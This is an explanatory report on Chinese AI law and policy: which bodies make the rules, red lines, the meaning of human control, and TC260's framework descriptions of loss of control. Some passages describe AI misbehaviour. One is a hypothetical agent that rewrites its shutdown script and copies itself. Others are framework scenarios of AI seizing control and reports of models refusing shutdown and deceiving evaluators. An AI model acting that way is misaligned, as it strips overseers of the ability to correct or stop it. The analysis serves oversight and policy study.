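# China's red lines on AI and human control of the most capable models

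## Who sets China's AI rules and what a red line means in them

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through general laws on cybersecurity and data, a growing set of ministry-level rules, technical standards and many policy statements. It has no single AI law. Chinese officials often say that AI must stay safe and controllable and that people must keep control of it, and they speak of "red lines" (红线) that nobody may cross. Some of these lines are legal bans that carry penalties, while others appear only in speeches, so working out what China has ruled out requires checking who issued each line and in what kind of text.

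Much of the concern is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Human control means that people can decide, intervene in and stop what such a model does. Loss of control (失控) means that they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Losing control of a chatbot that drafts advertising copy would be a nuisance. A model is critical when its capability or the place where people use it would make losing control of it severely harmful.

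AI agents (智能体), systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools, have made the worry more concrete. In a state-television interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said the shift from models that answer questions to agents that act came at the end of 2025. Many Chinese models also have open weights, which means anyone can download their parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and then run or modify the model. The developer cannot recall those copies. China's economic planning agency said Chinese models had been downloaded over 10 billion times worldwide by mid-2026, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

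### The bodies that speak for China

The Chinese Communist Party ranks above the state bodies that write the rules. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's work plan for the year, puts all lawmaking under Party leadership, and in particular under the "centralised and unified" leadership of the Party's Central Committee. Both the government and the Party approved the cabinet's legislative agenda for 2026, according to Table.Media's *State Council* (2026).

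The National People's Congress (NPC) makes China's laws, as does its Standing Committee between the NPC's yearly meetings. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits bills to the Standing Committee and issues its own regulations. It submitted 60 bills and made or revised 165 regulations in the five years to 2025, according to Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

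The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body in the day-to-day regulation of AI. It wrote or led most of the AI-specific rules, runs the filing and security assessments that many services must pass before launch, and coordinates enforcement. It is also a Party office under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The draft rules on AI ethics review list it under that name, alongside the industry ministry, as an issuing body (*(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

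The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and helps write standards and ethics rules. The Standing Committee removed its minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026. The police ministry handles AI-enabled fraud and other crime, and the market regulator handles unfair competition. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts technical documents under the CAC's guidance. In March 2026 it announced a separate working group for AI safety standards, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) noted.

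The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. It published a position paper on AI ethics in 2022, and in 2023 China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for other states to endorse. The defence ministry speaks on military AI. Neither ministry regulates Chinese AI companies.

### Which texts bind

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, sorts the rules into laws, administrative measures and technical standards. The table also includes the State Council's regulations and the less binding texts, which contain most of the discussion of human control.

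| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace | Binding, below laws |
| Departmental measures | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Binding on those they name, below the two above |
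| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content | Binding in its field |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services | Not enforceable in itself |
| Policy opinions | State Council, ministries | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Steer officials; no penalties for companies |
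| Technical guidance | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | None |
| Speeches, initiatives, position papers | Leaders, ministries, spokespersons | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None |

A rule's legal rank limits the penalties it can set. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a department acting on its own authority can create little beyond warnings, public criticism and capped fines. Heavier penalties require a law or a State Council regulation. Most of China's AI-specific rules are departmental measures, so their force depends largely on older laws about networks, data and personal information.

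The documents in the bottom rows of the table still have influence, even though they are not binding. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. So a diplomatic text led to technical guidance, and neither has legal force. But according to Legal 500, the guidance has in turn influenced binding measures and standards. Wen describes the Framework as a ruler that a regulator can hold up against a company, although it is not compulsory.

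Legal rank is a guide to what a regulator can lawfully punish, but it probably has less influence on what companies do. Because one party leads both lawmakers and regulators, a company may heed a leader's statement sooner than a ministry's rule, and may avoid more than the law forbids. But if a company has only a general principle to follow, it cannot tell which acts would bring a sanction, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has broken the principle.

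### The AI article and the missing AI law

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, has the highest legal rank but forbids nothing. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that the Standing Committee took up the amendment adding the article for its second reading on 24 October 2025 and adopted it four days later, with effect from 1 January 2026. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* calls the article the first statutory provision to promote the safe development of AI.

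The draft of Article 20 provided for state support of basic research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, stronger risk monitoring and tighter safety regulation, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The article places obligations on the state and does not require developers to do or refrain from anything, so it is not a red line. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* accordingly treats it as a "general clause" that may prepare the way for later rules. Regulators can now cite a statute when they write AI measures.

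A general AI law could contain a red line. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law among the items to prepare for the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan omitted the draft law and referred more loosely to legislation for AI's sound development, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments*.

During 2026 the promises grew firmer again. In Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), from March, Justice Minister He Rong spoke only of accelerating "research" on AI legislation. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that by May the State Council's agenda included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, mentioned "the AI Law" by name and promised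 to speed up its legislative process. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, announced faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports from the same briefing that Wang also wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

None of these officials gave a date. On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) stated that China still had no national AI statute. The Standing Committee was meeting that week, but Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026) named no AI law among the bills to be reviewed. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) listed none among the laws adopted on 6 November, and its only AI item was the ratification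 of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. As of early December 2026, a general AI law remains a plan, with no official draft known to be public. Once a bill appears, it may also take a while to pass, since the Antarctic law needed three reviews between December 2025 and November 2026.

Scholars have written their own draft AI laws, which have no legal effect. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Another, from China University of Political Science and Law, focuses particularly on "critical AI" and is listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Local legislatures are also experimenting with AI regulations. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the state news weekly Liaowang, presents these regulations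 as exploratory steps toward future national safety rules.

One argument for not hurrying is that departments can quickly write a narrow rule for each new technology, an approach Chinese lawyers and officials call "small-incision" lawmaking. The CAC and four other agencies used it for AI companions, issuing on 10 April 2026 what a University of Cologne blog describes as the first dedicated national regulation of such services anywhere. The drawback is that narrow rules follow products already on the market. A limit on what any developer may build, whatever the product, fits poorly into a rule about companions or labels.

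### Red lines, bottom lines and high lines

A red line is a limit that its author says must not be crossed. In Chinese usage, that limit may or may not be a law. When the CAC published a draft of binding measures on AI companions, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune used "content and conduct red lines" for the clauses that barred services from generating certain content, such as material that endangers national security or promotes violence. In September 2026, the television interviewer who questioned Wen about Framework 3.0 also spoke of red lines, this time for its list of forbidden conduct in downloading and using open-source models. The same programme had earlier described the Framework as guidance, not compulsory law.

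A red line prohibits something, while a "bottom line" (底线) is the minimum level of safety or security that policy requires the country to maintain, usually with no specified act or penalty. Speakers often mix the two. English versions of official statements often translate 底线 as "baseline", which hides its connection to "red line".

*Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng told a conference in Wuzhen on 9 November 2025 that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines". The report does not define a high line. In Party writing on discipline, the phrase usually refers to the standard that members should aspire to, as against the minimum they must keep. Li may have meant something similar, with high lines marking conduct that the law encourages and red lines marking conduct that it forbids, but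 this is a guess. He was clearly talking about lines that China was going to set.

### Four questions for any stated line

Since the label settles so little, it helps to put the same questions to every line, whoever announces it:

1. What act is forbidden?
2. Who is bound?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?

The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services specify what is forbidden, who is bound, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. They prohibit generating several kinds of content, including content that endangers national security, and they bind providers who offer generative AI to the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) checks compliance through filings and security assessments before launch and inspections afterwards. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included missing filings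 and harmful AI-generated information. Violations are punished under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. Where those have no matching provision, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise violators publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, order the provider to suspend the service.

This is a red line in the full sense, but it has limits. "Endangering national security" is a broad phrase, and the regulator decides what it covers. The measures do not apply to research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train and test a very capable model internally without being subject to them. The ban also concerns what a model outputs, not whether anyone can still stop it.

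In his speech in Wuzhen, Li said that "AI technology cannot deviate from the direction of human civilizational progress." This is a statement of principle, although it is worded like a prohibition. Li didn't specify which acts count as deviating or who is bound, so there is no violation to check for or punish. The statement therefore doesn't belong in a list of things that China has banned.

Official statements about human control tend to be harder to classify, because they often accompany a real rule. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying the aim was to "solidify the security baseline" and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Taken alone, the words about human control fail all four questions. The draft rule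 would restrict exports of core technology, including model weights, for models that were trained using "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. It does better on the four questions because it covers a specific act, binds exporters and provides a licensing procedure to check them. But the act is sending technology abroad, so a company could comply fully and still lose control of the same model in a data centre at home.

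A company that breaks a firm "must not" may still avoid full liability. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI, under which AI companies must not generate content that laws or regulations prohibit. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a company that has followed the law and taken reasonable and necessary measures could cite this as grounds for reduced liability or none. This seems sensible for ordinary harmful content, since no developer can guarantee every output. After an irreversible loss of control, however, the company's earlier care would matter less, and assigning blame would come too late.

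Some government advisers have asked for more than the existing red lines. At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called for the government to set red lines (Ji, *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*, South China Morning Post). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important external adviser to the State Council. He is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety.

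The content bans of 2023 had been in force for more than two years by then, so the two advisers presumably had something else in mind. Xue wanted clear red lines for AI applications. Jiang Xiaojuan argued that uses of AI that replace human labour without improving service or helping the environment deserved careful scrutiny, and that the government must step in where technology does people extreme harm. Their proposals suggest that people close to the State Council did not think the existing rules had settled which uses of AI are off limits. Neither proposal, as reported, was about losing control of a frontier model. The NDRC's announcement in November included monitoring of AI's effect on employment and a safety net for affected workers, but it did not list any use of AI that employers must avoid.

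## What "always under human control" requires

Chinese officials rarely name a forbidden act when they talk about human control, so readers must infer the requirement from the wording. Of the six most important statements between June 2019 and July 2026, three call for AI to remain "always" under human control, and the other three refer to "controllable" AI or a stop button. None of the six is a law or sets a penalty.

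### The wording from 2019 to 2026

On 17 June 2019 a national committee of experts on AI governance published eight principles for developing AI responsibly. The fifth is headed "Secure/safe and controllable" in *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a research project now at Stanford University. The committee wanted AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and easier to audit and trace. It treated controllability as a quality of the system, much like reliability, and did not say who would control the systems. The eighth principle uses the word "always", but about the direction of AI's development. DigiChina translates the goal as AI that always benefits "society", but the Chinese original says 人类, "humanity".

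The same committee went much further in its ethics norms of 25 September 2021. Article 3 gives people "fully autonomous decision-making rights", in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). People also have the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or "terminate" a system's operation at any time. The passage ends with the duty to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

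"Terminate" is probably too strong a translation. The Chinese text of the norms uses 中止, which in Chinese legal usage normally means suspending something that may later resume. Its homophone 终止 means ending something permanently. A right to do either would let people interrupt a system that is doing harm, but a right to suspend leaves open whether the system may restart and who decides.

Under later articles of the norms, suppliers should give users a simple way to choose or leave an AI mode. They should also monitor their systems, respond to users' reports and be ready to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) lawfully intervene in a system. The committee did not define the relevant parties, who could be customers, courts or the CAC. As CSET notes, it also set out no means of enforcement and no punishment for violators. The OECD's database of AI policies lists the norms as non-binding.

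Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, described human control in more practical terms on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He wanted to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to the English text in AGORA, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The UN's English record, the Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), has "pause button" instead. Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the Chinese record has 停止键, which means "stop button". The UN's English is therefore weaker than what he said, unlike the English version of the 2021 norms, which is stronger than the original.

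Zhang's wording also differs from the norms in substance. The norms grant a right to halt a system, while he asked for the ability to halt one, which is more demanding because people can have the right to stop a machine without being able to. But he asked for this ability only "at critical moments", while the norms grant the right "at any time". He called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and said that "risks beyond human control" must not occur. The only such risk he described was machines that kill autonomously.

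Three months later, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The full text, the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), puts the duty on "R&D entities", which should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Of the six statements, it identifies most clearly who must act. The same paragraph proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, with stricter management for riskier kinds.

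The phrase then disappeared. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, includes "ensuring safety and controllability" among its aims but never mentions human control. Its safety section calls for risk assessment, emergency response and ways of tracing AI services. The drafters gave no reason for the change, and there is little reason to read much into it because the phrase returned within a year.

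Xi used the phrase himself at the next conference, on 17 July 2026. In his keynote, published in an official English version as *Full text* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also spoke of constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January as a risk of future technologies in general. TC260 addressed the same risk in principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 that September.

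It is uncertain how much the speech changed. Arcesati doubts that it shows a concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift, since safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks. She adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. The wording also became less specific as the speakers became more senior. The experts of 2021 listed rights to refuse, withdraw and halt, and the ambassador asked for a stop button. The president named the kinds of system the state should build but did not say what any individual should be able to do.

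### "Controllable" and its second use

The Chinese for "controllable" is 可控, from 可, "can", and 控, "control". Like the English word, it doesn't specify who controls what. The fuller phrase 安全可控, "secure and controllable", has a history outside AI safety. A Chinese industry alliance used it in a draft pledge on AI in 2019, and the commentary to New America's *Translation* identified it as one link between the pledge and wider trends in Chinese digital governance.

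According to Arcesati, "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, among other things. The last of these usually appears as 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which describes chips, operating systems and other products that China can make and maintain without foreign suppliers who might cut it off.

A technology can be "independent and controllable" and still be out of human control. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Chinese chips with Chinese software, and the model then evades every attempt to shut it down. The technology is independent and controllable because no foreign government could have interrupted the project, but nobody controls the model. Conversely, suppose a hospital in Chengdu rents an American model over the internet, and both the hospital's staff and the American company can halt it whenever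 they like. People control that model, but China depends on a foreign supplier for it.

The surrounding text usually shows which meaning a speaker intends. In Xi's speech, "secure and controllable" opens the same paragraph in which he calls for AI to be always under human control, so he was at least partly talking about people and machines. The Chinese version of the 2025 Action Plan lists 安全可控 as a principle next to respect for sovereignty, where it could have either meaning. The plan's safety section covers risk assessment and emergency response, which suggests that the term refers to the behaviour of AI systems. The commerce ministry mixed the two meanings when it proposed export controls in October 2026, because it justified keeping technology in China partly by the need for human control.

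### Four meanings of human control

Even officials who clearly mean people's control over machines can use the phrase for quite different arrangements. Diplomats have had this problem for years in talks on autonomous weapons. In a report for Tsinghua University on the politics of "human control", Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023) found that states disagreed about its technical, operational and decision-making aspects. For AI in general, four meanings are worth separating.

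| Meaning | What has to be true | Nearest official wording |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes the decision | The system may advise, but a person chooses | "Fully autonomous decision-making rights" (2021 norms) |
| A person can intervene | Someone can correct or restrict the system while it runs | Suppliers help "relevant parties" intervene (2021 norms) |
| A person can stop the system | A halt works whenever someone orders it | Right to halt "at any time" (2021 norms); "stop button" (Zhang, 2023) |
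| The state can direct developers | Authorities can make a company change, withhold or withdraw a model | Laws, monitoring and emergency response (Xi, 2026) |

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Warehouse staff may be able to shut off scheduling software at once, even though it makes thousands of choices a day without asking anyone. A radiologist who signs off on every scan makes each decision but cannot shut down the hospital's software. A regulator may have complete legal authority over a developer whose engineers do not know how to correct their model.

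The word "always" makes it more important which meaning of control is intended. If a person always had to make the decision, AI agents would be ruled out, because they are meant to carry out many steps unprompted. The Chinese government is very unlikely to intend this, since it promotes AI across the economy under its "AI Plus" policy. Chinese officials do insist on a human decision in some settings. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for a human decision on using nuclear weapons, and Chinese policy on agents leaves the final decision to users. Elsewhere, "always" more plausibly means that people must be able to intervene and stop a system at any moment, even if they seldom do.

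Even that reading requires that an operator can stop the system at any time, not only during office hours. Stopping it may also do harm, for instance when it is balancing a power grid or running a ventilator. In such cases, people control the system only if they can safely carry on without it. None of the six statements mentions this requirement, although it matters most where a model is critical.

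### Approval by routine

A bank employee might receive 500 loan recommendations a day from an AI system and approve each within a few seconds. A person has formally made every decision, but if the employee never reads the files, the outcome would be the same if the bank removed the employee.

The 2021 norms give some reason to think that this falls short. They call for "fully" autonomous decision-making (充分自主), and someone who confirms whatever appears on the screen is not deciding autonomously in any ordinary sense. An essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, also supports this view. As Arcesati reads it, the Party seems to be leaning towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement. Under that idea, people could lose control of a system that follows every instruction if they stopped thinking about its recommendations.

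It is hard to check whether an employee's approval is real because the norms set no minimum time for review, do not specify what the reviewer must see, and require no record of refusals. An inspector could ask whether the employee had the information to disagree, had time to use it, and would be penalised for slowing the queue. An approval rate of 100 per cent over several months would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the recommendations might all be good.

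For small, reversible decisions, a bank might have better control if it let the system decide and had staff examine fifty cases a day carefully. Staff would make fewer of the decisions but would have a better chance of noticing when the system goes wrong. A rule requiring a human signature on every decision would prevent this, and would probably lead to more approvals given without thought.

### A stop command that the model resists

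Suppose an AI agent with permission to edit files on a company's servers is working through a long task there, and an engineer orders it to stop. Stopping would leave the task unfinished, so the agent changes the script that would shut it down and keeps working.

The engineer still has every right that the 2021 norms describe but can no longer exercise them, so Zhang's formula captures this case better than the norms do. People also cannot rely on the model's cooperation, because a stop command that works only if the model chooses to obey is a request, however reliably the model has obeyed in the past. To stop the agent dependably, the engineer must be able to cut the power, withdraw its passwords or disconnect the server, and the agent must have no access to the controls for any of these.

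But an external switch may not be enough either. If the agent has already started copies of itself on other machines, switching off one server leaves the rest running. The engineer needs to know where all the copies are and to notice in time that something is wrong. That second need is a good reason to link control to early warning, as Zhang and Xi both did in their remarks.

In this case, humans had control under some of the four meanings but not others. The engineer decided that the agent should stop, tried to intervene and failed. The state could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, but the order would have no effect on an agent that the company could not stop. Legal authority over developers is useful mainly beforehand, when the state can use it to make them build a stop mechanism and test it against a model that tries to get around it. None of the six statements describes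 such a test.

### A system that the state can halt but its user cannot

Suppose a city uses AI to decide who receives housing support. The city government can suspend the system with a phone call, but a rejected applicant can neither suspend it nor ask for a decision made without it, and may not know it exists.

The city has human control if that means some human being can stop the system, or if it means the state can direct the developer. But the applicant has none of the rights in Article 3 of the 2021 norms, which include refusing an AI service and withdrawing from it. The norms assign these rights to 人类, which can mean humanity as a whole or simply human beings. The authorities can exercise the rights on everyone's behalf if the word is read collectively, but the applicant has a claim to them if it is read individually.

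Giving every individual all of these powers would be unwise. If any resident could halt the software that runs a city's traffic lights, one angry driver could cause a pile-up. The norms list withdrawing from an interaction separately from halting a system, which suggests a reasonable division. A user should be able to leave and have a person handle the case, while a smaller group with the necessary knowledge should be able to stop the system for everybody. The committee did not spell out this division or say who should be in the smaller group when the state operates the system.

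### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models reverse the housing example. A user can stop their own copy by closing the program, but the developer cannot stop every copy, and Chinese regulators cannot reach those abroad. Chinese models have been downloaded billions of times, and a dangerous flaw found after release would stay in circulation as long as anyone kept a copy of the flawed model. Some users would switch to a corrected version, but someone who wanted the dangerous ability would have no reason to.

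So a person can stop any one copy of the model, but no one can stop every copy. Whether that matters depends on what the model can do. It doesn't matter for a system that translates menus, but if a model could help people attack a power grid, or could act as an agent that resists shutdown, control would depend on the good behaviour of everyone who had the file.

China's statements have not resolved the tension between human control and open release. The 2023 Initiative asks developers to keep AI always under human control and also calls for making AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". Xi likewise urged countries in 2026 to "encourage open source", a few sentences before his remarks on human control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's collection, takes this to mean that China is not yet ready to give up open release, despite the growing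 risks. She expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

Testing should come before release, because the decision to publish the weights is the last one that applies to every copy. A developer or regulator who wants a model to remain under human control must therefore decide beforehand whether letting anyone run it unsupervised would be acceptable. If not, the six statements don't show how publishing the weights could be compatible with "always".

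Downloading a model does increase control in the other sense of 可控. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that runs a Chinese model on its own computers does not depend on a company in Hangzhou or California to keep the service going. Having its own copy gives the country independent control of the model, though it also makes the model impossible to recall. This may help explain why Chinese officials promote both ideas without apparent discomfort.

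### Whether human control means Party control

The Human Rights Foundation, a New York organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, objects that human control of AI in China means, in practice, control by the Communist Party. Considerable evidence supports this. The Party leads China's lawmaking, and the CAC is also a Party office. Arcesati lists political control first among the word's possible meanings. When the ethics norms came out, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* reported that their emphasis on users' rights also suited Beijing's aim of reining in large technology companies.

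The norms contain a partial answer. Under Article 7, those who manage AI should define the limits of their powers and respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and they must not use power improperly to infringe lawful rights. But no body enforces Article 7 or any other part of the norms. An official who kept a harmful system running for political reasons would violate Article 7, and the norms give nobody the means to overrule him.

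A defender of the Chinese position can reply that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system, whoever that is. This is correct, though limited. A frontier model that resisted shutdown would be outside everyone's control, including the Party's, and a democratic government would need the same technical means of stopping it. The Party also has strong reasons to want those means, since it is unlikely to welcome any powerful actor it cannot command. Critics who dismissed all Chinese talk of human control as a cover for censorship would miss this shared interest.

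However, the reply does not show that China's existing controls are the ones such an emergency would need. Training a model to avoid forbidden political topics gives the authorities influence over what it writes, but does not show that it would obey an order to stop. A company could pass every content check without ever having tried to shut down a model that was working against it. Tight political control over Chinese AI services is therefore weak evidence that China could contain a frontier model.

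The reply also fails to meet the objection when the system works exactly as the authorities wish. Software that tracks members of a religious minority, for example, responds to its operators' commands, and they can switch it off within seconds. The state can also direct the company that built it. Human control is complete in the technical sense, but the people being tracked cannot refuse the software or withdraw from it, although the 2021 norms promise both to "humans" in general. The Foundation's objection is right in this case, and a better stop button would not help the people being tracked.

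The two sides are largely talking about different dangers. The reply is strongest for a critical model that may stop obeying anyone, and the objection is strongest for systems that obey too well. In the first case, the urgent need is a working way to halt the model, and it is better for even an unaccountable government to have one than for nobody to. A country could address both dangers by building reliable ways to stop AI and letting a court or another independent body order their use, including against the government, but none of China's six statements proposes this.

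## How official texts describe loss of control

All three versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, describe how people might lose control of AI. In 2024 the committee described a future AI that might try to take power from people. It later added a principle on preventing loss of control and a scale for grading risks. By September 2026 it was citing reports of models that had refused to shut down and had broken into real computer systems.

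### What 失控 can mean

Chinese writers use one word, 失控, for loss of control. It has no established definition for AI, according to Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In ordinary usage, the word simply means the opposite of control. Li identifies two dimensions: a system may fail to follow set rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it.

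Under his proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if either it does not pursue the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

A system can easily depart from its objective without people losing the ability to stop it, and the reverse can also happen. If a warehouse robot keeps taking boxes to the wrong shelf until a worker switches it off, it has departed from its objective, but nobody has lost the ability to stop it. A trading program, on the other hand, could make money exactly as its owners hoped and break no rule, while running on so many rented servers that they could not halt it.

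Li's definition covers both cases, but it would also cover a chatbot that invents a court ruling, since nobody intended that. That makes it too broad for deciding when a regulator should declare an emergency. The narrower sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, includes the trading program and leaves out the chatbot.

The word 失控 ("loss of control") also has a use that fits neither dimension well. In Framework 2.0, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists could use AI to learn how to make them. The state would lose control over dangerous knowledge even though the model was following its user's instructions. So a Chinese writer who uses 失控 may not be worried about AI that resists people.

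Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent, pays for its computing and plans its work has overall control of it. If the agent then disables its own shutdown script without an order from the company, the company lacks effective control over that act.

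The analogy is useful for assigning responsibility after an incident but less so during one, when an engineer needs to know whether she can stop the agent, regardless of who gave the orders. A severity scale would help more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, proposes one that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. With such a scale, a regulator could record the misdirected robot as a deviation and keep the stronger terms for cases that people struggle to contain.

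### The scenario in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The earliest description of the scenario is one sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which says that a future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The committee listed this last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and threats to the traditional social order. None of the four governance principles in that version dealt with loss of control.

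The official English says that "there is a risk" of all this. The Chinese appears more cautious, since The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* translates it as "could not be ruled out". At the time, the scenario looked remote even to people who took the document seriously. A commentary for lawyers on DataGuidance said that some of the Framework's risks "may be very far from us at this stage", while others were daily concerns.

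In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 kept the chain of events but added that a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in AI's intelligence, beyond what people expected, might trigger it. AI would then gather resources and copy itself. The committee also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control.

For the first time, there were countermeasures aimed at loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". Developers should also test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's parallel English text says developers "will be required" to do so, but the Chinese has no word for "required".

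TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The framework calls for attention to whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. It still describes AI's escape from human control as something that "may even" occur.

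| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might lead to loss of control | Fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence | Self-accelerating improvement, already visible |
| What AI might do | Acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, compete with people for control | The same | Escape human control; agents may also break rules and attack systems in pursuit of legitimate tasks |
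| Misbehaviour reported with the risk | None | None | Refusing shutdown, deceiving evaluators, breaking into outside systems |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Principle 1.5 | Principle 1.5, rewritten around agents and emergency systems |
| Grading | Suggested for AI systems | Three dimensions, five levels of risk | Three dimensions, five levels, more weight on matching measures |

The difference between a leap and an acceleration in AI capability matters for policy. If AI became far more capable overnight, monitoring might give no useful warning, and people would have to rely on safeguards already in place. If improvement sped up over months, developers and regulators could measure it and would have some chance of acting in time. Both may also occur together, since a process that speeds itself up can look gradual at first and abrupt later.

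Principle 1.5 changed in a similar direction. The 2025 version covered criteria for trustworthy AI, including "value alignment", and strict prevention of any loss of control that threatened humanity's survival and development. In 2026 TC260 named the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent risk and called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had listed the same four measures in a speech in Shanghai two months earlier, so TC260 was probably following him. Both versions end by calling for AI to always be under human control.

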